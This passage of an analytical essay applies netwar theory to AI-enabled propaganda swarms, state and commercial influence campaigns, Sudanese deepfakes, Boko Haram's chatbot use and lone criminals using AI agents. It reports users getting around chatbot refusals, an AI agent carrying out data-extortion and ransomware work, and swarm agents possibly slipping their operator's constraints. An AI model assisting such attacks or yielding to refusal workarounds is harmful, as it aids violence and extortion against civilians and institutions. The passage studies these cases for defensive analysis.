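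They also say that propagandists are already flooding the web with text meant for chatbots to absorb, and give Pravda, a network of Russian websites, as an example. Chatbots sometimes cite Pravda's pages, but researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern attribute this to gaps in credible information, not to deliberate manipulation of the models, according to The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026).

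Schroeder and colleagues compare campaigns run with AI to one run by people. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization linked to the oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, spread propaganda through false Twitter accounts. Just 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and a 2023 study by Eady and colleagues, which Schroeder and colleagues cite, detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to sow distrust, and that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that its staff faced.

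The 2016 result fits a less alarming interpretation equally well. If the agency's problem was that its posts rarely reached more than a small audience, writing more and better posts wouldn't have helped much. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence campaigns for OpenAI, similarly said in a 2024 story carried by LAist that AI helps with volume and translation, but operators still need a credible way to get their content in front of people. A swarm is supposed to solve this by building its own audience from inside a community, but nobody has yet shown that it can.

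### Defenses

Schroeder and colleagues don't think any defense will be foolproof, and mainly want to make swarms more expensive and easier to detect. They propose that platforms constantly monitor for statistically unlikely coordination, with public audits. Platforms that refused could lose advertising or their place in app stores. Because the monitoring looks at coordination instead of content, nobody has to rule on what is true. They also suggest optional "AI shields" that label or hide suspicious posts, tests of detectors against simulated swarms, and ways for people to prove they are human while staying anonymous. They worry most about their proposal to answer propaganda with clearly labeled AI agents, since a government could use such agents to suppress dissent.

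They also want an "AI Influence Observatory", in which universities, nongovernmental organizations and international institutions would share evidence. This is close to what Arquilla and Ronfeldt called counternetwar.

Genuine protest movements also coordinate in sudden bursts, as Schroeder and colleagues admit, so a detector could easily mistake something like the British fuel protests of 2000 for an AI swarm. Requiring people to use their real identities would deter bots but also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

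### Is a swarm a netwar actor?

By the 1993 definition, yes. A swarm that tries to change what a population believes is waging netwar, whoever runs it.

The later definition depends on organization, and by that standard the swarm is less of a network than it looks. It looks like an all-channel network to its audience, but agents that synchronize with a central node form a hub network. If that node goes down and has no backup, they all lose coordination at once. The Cairo Review's *The War over Wartime Narratives* calls the general arrangement "synthetic plurality", meaning many apparently independent voices that a single operator controls.

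The later definition also requires the protagonists to organize as a network, and software that posts on someone's behalf isn't obviously a protagonist. In most cases, a swarm of AI agents is better understood as a weapon than as a netwar actor. Arquilla and Ronfeldt doubted that the 1999 attack on NATO's website was netwar, and giving the hackers 10,000 AI agents would have made them more effective without changing how they were organized. If many independent groups each ran some agents and coordinated with one another, that would be netwar, because the people would form a network.

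Arquilla and Ronfeldt's 2001 book contains a precedent for AI swarms. FloodNet, the tool that Zapatista supporters used to overwhelm websites, needed mass participation. A later version, Tribal FloodNet, let one person do the same thing, and activists called it undemocratic. They had a point about legitimacy, and the tool also meant that a large attack no longer showed that many people supported it. AI swarms take this further because they can imitate a crowd's conversations, while Tribal FloodNet could imitate only its web traffic.

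A swarm also avoids many of the problems that make human networks hard to run, because it has no human members. Of the five levels of a network's strength, it still needs organization and technology. But its agents don't need to trust each other, instructions can replace doctrine, and the story only has to convince the audience. It has no free-riders and needs no long meetings to reach consensus. Cheap email did little to solve these problems for human networks.

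An AI agent can't fill a gap in a blockade the way protesters in Seattle did, so an operator who wants a blockade has to use the swarm to persuade real people to take the risk. Schroeder and colleagues also raise the possibility that agents will develop their own norms and division of labor and abandon their operator's constraints. Such a swarm would be much more like a real network, and its operator would again have to worry about loyalty.

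### What the experiments measured

Schroeder and colleagues cite much stronger research on whether AI can write convincing text than on whether swarms can change politics. Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI tools. The site published more, and in a survey experiment its AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones. In a study by Williams and colleagues (2025), people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods written by people.

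Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average. Schroeder and colleagues use this result both as evidence of the danger and as support for defensive agents. But the participants had agreed to a long conversation, and the chatbot was arguing for the truth. Someone scrolling past a few posts gives them far less attention. None of these studies tests a large group of agents pretending to be independent people, which is what distinguishes a swarm.

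### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026

The operations that investigators have caught use AI in more mundane ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at online publications. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both.

The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they also produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. They ran a front called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its local employees did much of the research themselves, apparently without knowing they were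 working for Russians.

The campaign had its widest success with an old-fashioned hoax. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites a Peruvian outlet's report that one such event took place. A Polish news site covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

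The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though it's unclear from that figure how many people read the articles. Some placements were easy to get. For example, one of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without review. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

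Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians, because a few years earlier they would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets accepted. This seems to be the clearest benefit of AI in either campaign.

OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports ratings of 5 for the Russian operation, 4 for the Iranian articles and 2 for the Iranian comments. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that some AI-enabled campaigns rely on mass-produced, low-quality posts and get minimal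 engagement.

So the part of the Iranian campaign that most resembled a swarm did worst. That is weak evidence against the more alarming predictions, since batches of comments are much cruder than agents with memories that adapt to what people say. OpenAI can also report only on people who used its products and got caught. Its figures would not include someone running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the developer's supervision, and a convincing swarm might go undetected altogether.

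Both campaigns were netwar in the 1993 sense. The Russian one hardly qualifies under the later definition, because its operators were subordinates reporting to a superior, and they even took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Its researchers did not knowingly belong to any network. The operators used AI mainly for a hierarchy's paperwork, whereas Arquilla and Ronfeldt expected information technology to help networks at the expense of hierarchies.

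### The Rapid Support Forces in Sudan

The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that has fought Sudan's army since April 2023, have used faked recordings heavily, according to Small Wars Journal's *Violent Non-State Actors and Generative AI in Warfare* (2026). In October 2023, a TikTok channel that the journal links to the group released fake recordings of Omar al-Bashir, the former president, criticizing the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. Some of al-Bashir's supporters reportedly stopped backing the army as a result. In March 2024, a fake recording of al-Burhan ordering the mass killing of civilians got more than 230,000 views, and several politicians shared it.

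It is hard to be sure who made such recordings, and the journal gives no figure for how many supporters changed sides. African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* described deepfakes as routine in the war but still rudimentary, because voice-cloning models couldn't yet produce convincing Sudanese dialects.

Small Wars Journal argues that both sides in Sudan designed their disinformation to spread by word of mouth. Only 28.7 percent of Sudanese people had internet access at the start of 2024, and in some areas they could only get online through satellite terminals that the group's soldiers watched. Independent media had largely collapsed. A recording that reaches a few people with phones can still spread widely if they tell their friends and no journalist is around to check it. This gets around Nimmo's distribution problem by using people's real social ties,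 which a swarm has to fake.

The army responded with similar methods. It falsely claimed that every recording of the paramilitaries' leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, was AI-generated and that he was dead. Small Wars Journal also tentatively links the army to a wave of AI-generated videos after the paramilitaries captured El Fasher in October 2025 and massacred civilians there. The most popular video of begging children got nearly 40 million views, more than 150 times as many as the fake al-Burhan recording. View counts are a poor measure of influence, but these don't suggest that AI left the state at a disadvantage.

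The Rapid Support Forces are nonstate, but they are not a good example of a netwar actor. They began as a militia working for the Sudanese state, and they have a commander, a large media budget and foreign commercial connections.

### Have states or nonstate actors gained more?

States seem to have gained more so far, although the evidence is patchy. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Information Disorder and Irregular Warfare*, the political scientists Julia Morse and Tyler Pratt argue that a confused information environment favors authoritarian governments, which control what their own citizens see, over democracies, which need citizens to agree on basic facts. Their most detailed example, Russia's denial in 2014 that its troops were in Crimea, came well before today's AI tools. It shows that states can exploit this kind of confusion well, but not that AI has made them better at it.

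AI doesn't replace the staff and money that states can put into a campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (February 2026) reported that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI took those reports as evidence of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

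Private contractors complicate the comparison. OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, but couldn't identify the firm. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes an operation from Russia that appeared to be run by a marketing company and used AI tools from several companies. These firms are literally nonstate actors, but if their customers are governments, their success mostly adds to the power of states. Arquilla and Ronfeldt wrote in 2001 that some netwar actors might be agents of a state.

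Small groups may still have gained more relative to what they could do before. A militia that could never have hired a good impersonator can now clone a voice. But states can do this too, and when everyone can make convincing content, the advantage goes to those who can reach an audience. For now, those are usually the groups and states that can pay for front organizations, patient staff and access to real news outlets. A swarm that could build a trusted audience cheaply would change this and help small groups the most.

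## Small armed and criminal groups that use AI, 2022–2026

The difficulty of winning an audience has held back AI propaganda, but it matters less to a group that wants to attack a barracks or extort a hospital. Such a group usually needs skill more than an audience. Arquilla and Ronfeldt expected cheap messages to help small groups by connecting them with allies who had people or knowledge they lacked. If AI can provide the knowledge directly, a group may need fewer allies and could become more dangerous without becoming more networked.

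### How much difference skill makes

Brian Fishman's *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) argues that AI will strengthen small groups considerably. Fishman used to lead Facebook's work against terrorists and hate groups. He co-founded Cinder, which sells safety tools to AI companies, and discloses a commercial interest in the subject. He wrote most of the article in late 2024, and it doesn't use the word netwar.

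Much of the public debate is about catastrophes such as engineered pathogens. Fishman takes these seriously but thinks it also matters that AI can raise the skill of ordinary members. He compares this to programming, where AI has made mediocre engineers good and let people with no training build software. He expects something similar with targeted violence from a distance, mainly using drones, and thinks the first such attacks will probably come within a few years.

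Fishman also argues that terrorists can make do with worse technology than armies can. An army using a weapon that picks its own targets has to worry about hitting the wrong people, wasting an expensive system, and causing political fallout. Terrorists who are willing to attack civilians worry less about all three. Open-weight models that run on simple devices may therefore be good enough for terrorists, even if no army would rely on them. States are far better at developing AI, but Fishman thinks terrorists may be quicker to use crude versions of it.

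The weak point in this argument is that a group may not care exactly whom a weapon hits but still needs the weapon to work, and needs to test it without attracting the police. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian make this case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from CSIS, a Washington think tank. They argue that terrorist groups are mostly conservative about technology because a failed experiment can expose the whole organization. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Untrained attackers often fail because of stress or poor preparation, and AI doesn't supply the trust, money and experience that advanced operations need.

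Broekaert and Clarke describe a theory by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, who holds that violent extremists usually adopt technology that is cheap, simple and already on sale. Chatbots fit that description better than autonomous drones do, so the theory gives more reason to doubt that extremists will adopt the drones. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) found that adoption had been fairly slow and that groups mainly used AI to improve what they already did, as most businesses did at first.

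Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to bring "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", which is roughly what Fishman means by raising the floor. They and Fishman disagree more about how far competence can take a group that lacks everything else.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence of an armed group using AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in the country's northeast. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told Juelich that both main factions used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, to help with explosives, identify captured equipment, plan attacks and review them afterward. The chatbots refused some requests, but trained users often got around the refusals. Foreign jihadists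 came to the camps to teach selected commanders, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

Juelich told AFP that the groups had "really institutionalised" AI (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). This account is hard to reconcile with the view that terrorists have been slow to adopt AI and use it mostly for propaganda.

How much AI helped them is less clear. Some former members credited it with more powerful bombs. One said that after 60 of 200 fighters died in an attack, the group learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. But the losses alone might have taught them that. Juelich doesn't measure the improvement or claim that any attack would not have happened without AI.

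The evidence also comes from the memories of a few former members. According to ADF Magazine, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who probably saw more of the technology than most fighters did. But members of two rival factions, trained through different contacts, gave similar accounts, so they probably did not make most of it up.

Accounts of the study give different dates for its interviews. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) puts them in 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024. The earlier dates fit the events the interviewees described better than the interviews themselves, since *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) also places the interviews in the year before the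 study came out. Chow reports that the group used AI throughout 2024 and as late as mid-2025. The chatbots of that period and many of their safeguards were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the study may be a poor guide to what such a group could do now.

Within each faction, AI strengthened the hierarchy. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots. They passed questions up to commanders or a specialist AI unit, who consulted the chatbot and sent the answer back down. According to Small Wars Journal, leaders restricted AI to trusted, trained operators and to certain ranks to keep oversight. Arquilla and Ronfeldt had expected information technology to let people bypass this kind of chain of command.

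The relations between groups look more like netwar. Juelich thinks jihadist groups passed on knowledge of AI through the same channels they had long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics. Because the rival factions learned from different contacts, cutting off one set of trainers would not have stopped both. Boko Haram's factions are therefore best described as hierarchies linked by a network, a mixture that Arquilla and Ronfeldt's theory allows for. There is little sign that AI made either faction more networked internally.

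### People who plot alone

Lone plotters have no commander to restrict their access to AI, but they also have no AI unit to consult. In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) report a notable rise that year in their own database of cases in which people used AI to plan violence. Plotters used AI to learn about weapons and security, to make images of a planned attack, and to refine their plans in conversation with it. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* mentions cases in the United States, Canada and Israel, among other countries.

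CSIS describes a similar case from India. Investigators there reportedly link the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, and say the suspect learned about making a weapon from YouTube and ChatGPT. Because the suspect reportedly used both, it is hard to say what the chatbot added.

A database of plots that involved AI has the same problem on a larger scale, because it contains no plots without AI for comparison. Far more people used chatbots in 2025 than in 2023, so more plotters would have used them even if chatbots gave them no advantage. Investigators have probably also become better at checking suspects' chat histories.

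Attack figures from Europe don't show a large effect from AI in 2025. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union that year, including those that failed or that police stopped. The figure for 2024 was 58, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Most of the attacks and plots in 2025 involved lone actors or small cells that had formed on their own and used simple methods. The decline doesn't show that AI made no difference, because many things affect these totals and one serious attack could matter more than a dozen minor ones.

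Lone plotters who belong to a wider online movement fit netwar better than Boko Haram does. Byman and Subrahmanian write that the most persistent threat in the United States often comes from individuals and small cells that are highly networked online but have no formal organization. This structure is close to leaderless resistance.

Under leaderless resistance, attackers avoid contact with comrades, which protects them from one another's mistakes but has always left them with nobody to learn from. A chatbot partly solves this problem by answering each attacker's questions. It doesn't help them strike together, because they still don't know one another. AI should therefore help leaderless resistance more than swarming.

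A plotter who consults a commercial chatbot instead of a comrade also gives up some of the secrecy that leaderless resistance is meant to provide, because the questions create a record that the company or the police may find. Broekaert and Webber could only include cases in which someone had discovered the AI use.

### The criminal without a gang

Criminal cases offer stronger evidence that AI can replace people. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that a criminal had used its AI agent to steal data and threaten to publish it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) says the criminal targeted at least 17 organizations, including some in healthcare, government and the emergency services. Anthropic's longer *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the operation as "potentially affecting" at least 17 in the previous month. It is therefore safest to treat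 17 as a count of targets, since some may not have lost data or paid anything.

The agent did much of the technical work, chose which data to take, and used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic judged that such an attack would otherwise have needed a team.

Recruiting a team is hard for criminals because any accomplice might steal the money or talk to the police. An all-channel network of 20 people has 190 links that can fail this way. One person running 19 AI agents has only 19 links, and the agents don't take a share of the money. But this is an extreme form of hub network, so arresting that one person ends the operation. It also isn't netwar under either definition, because one criminal with software isn't a network and extortion for money isn't meant to change what a population believes.

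Another criminal in the same reports used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and sold it online for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thinks this person could not have made it work without AI. The seller and buyers didn't need a shared story or much trust, so in Ronfeldt's fourfold scheme they resembled a market more than a network.

A year later, Anthropic saw lone operators as part of a wider trend. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 and describes a politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking individuals and a state spy. Each sustained a campaign against multiple victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. CyberScoop summarized the report as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. States still have other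 advantages, such as being able to protect their hackers from arrest, and they use the same tools. In the report's Russian espionage case, the operators automated much of their work with AI and targeted more than 20 organizations.

The best example of netwar in the 2026 report is a set of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. The affiliates appeared to be separate and used their own tools, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to the same operation. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same affiliate stole login credentials from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. AI made the affiliates more productive, but they still operated as a loose network.

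Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were unusual, and it can see only how people use its own models. It also studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Arquilla and Ronfeldt similarly ranked organization above technology, but they meant how people are organized.

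### Which of the five levels AI can supply

Technology is the easiest of the five levels for AI to supply. A small group can now use AI for software, translation and technical advice that it once had to hire or train someone to provide. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) says Anthropic also found people in China, Russia and Yemen using Claude for weapons work, which suggests the demand extends well beyond hacking. But to make physical weapons, a group still needs materials and people who can handle them.

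AI can supply part of a network's doctrine. It can teach tactics, as former Boko Haram members said it did, and give an AI agent detailed instructions. But members of a human network also need to agree on principles and follow them under pressure, and advice from a chatbot doesn't make them do so.

At the narrative level, AI makes it easy to write a story and adapt it for different audiences. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that most propaganda fails, often because groups discredit themselves through brutality or infighting. Better writing won't do much to help a group whose supporters have seen this conduct.

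AI can do some organizational work too. A lone criminal can use AI agents in place of staff, and a scattered movement might use AI to share information and divide tasks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that coordination through AI would be most valuable in fragmented conflicts, where many armed groups operate without a common command. This use would strengthen netwar the most, but in most cases so far, people have used AI to do tasks for one group or one person.

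Of the levels in netwar theory, social ties are the hardest for AI to supply. Byman and Subrahmanian worry that chatbots could act as mentors for isolated people and encourage them toward violence. That could replace some of a recruiter's work, but it doesn't help a group judge whether a new member can be trusted.

Social ties can also restrain a group. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that terrorists who depend on a local population for recruits and supplies risk losing them if they kill indiscriminately. Someone who needs only an AI model has no such supporters to lose. Byman and Subrahmanian also worry more about nihilistic individuals and cults seeking mass casualties than about most established groups. So a lack of social ties, which Arquilla and Ronfeldt consider a weakness, may make a capable loner more dangerous.

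### Open-weight models

Anthropic could ban the extortionist from its service, but nobody can cut off a person who has downloaded an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that recent open-weight models performed about as well in hacking and related security work as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On general ability, the research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

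The gap in cybersecurity was therefore short and shrinking. Even with a ten-month gap, an open-weight model as good at hacking as the one in the August 2025 extortion case would have been available by mid-2026. Such a model may also refuse very little. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI.

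Fishman's argument about open-weight models doesn't depend on how far they trail the best models, because a model doesn't need to be nearly that good to guide a drone. The open models that trail by only a few months are too large to run on a cheap drone or an ordinary laptop, so anyone who wants to use one has to buy expensive hardware or rent it from a company that might notice misuse. Fishman therefore wants firms that host open models to build teams that look for abuse, though he accepts that this won't stop people who run models on their own machines.

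### AI for counterterrorism

Governments have the same technology and much more data to use it on. Byman and Subrahmanian describe systems that transcribe and translate phone calls, track vehicles from drones or satellites, and connect records held in separate databases. Connecting records could help with counternetwar, because agencies have always found it hard to combine what they know. AI can match two agencies' records in seconds, but only if the agencies agree to share them.

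Lone attackers remain difficult to find because they are so rare. Suppose a country of 10 million people contains 100 would-be attackers, and an AI system flags 99 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 99 would-be attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so about one flagged person in a thousand is a would-be attacker. Byman and Subrahmanian warn that officials may trust such systems too much, and that surveillance built for counterterrorism could become a tool of political control.

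The same system works far better against a network. If the police already know one member, who has 200 contacts including ten accomplices, the system flags about ten accomplices and two innocent people among them. Police have always been able to follow a group's links, and AI lets them follow many more at once. Small groups therefore have more reason to cut their links, and AI also makes it easier for them to work without those links.
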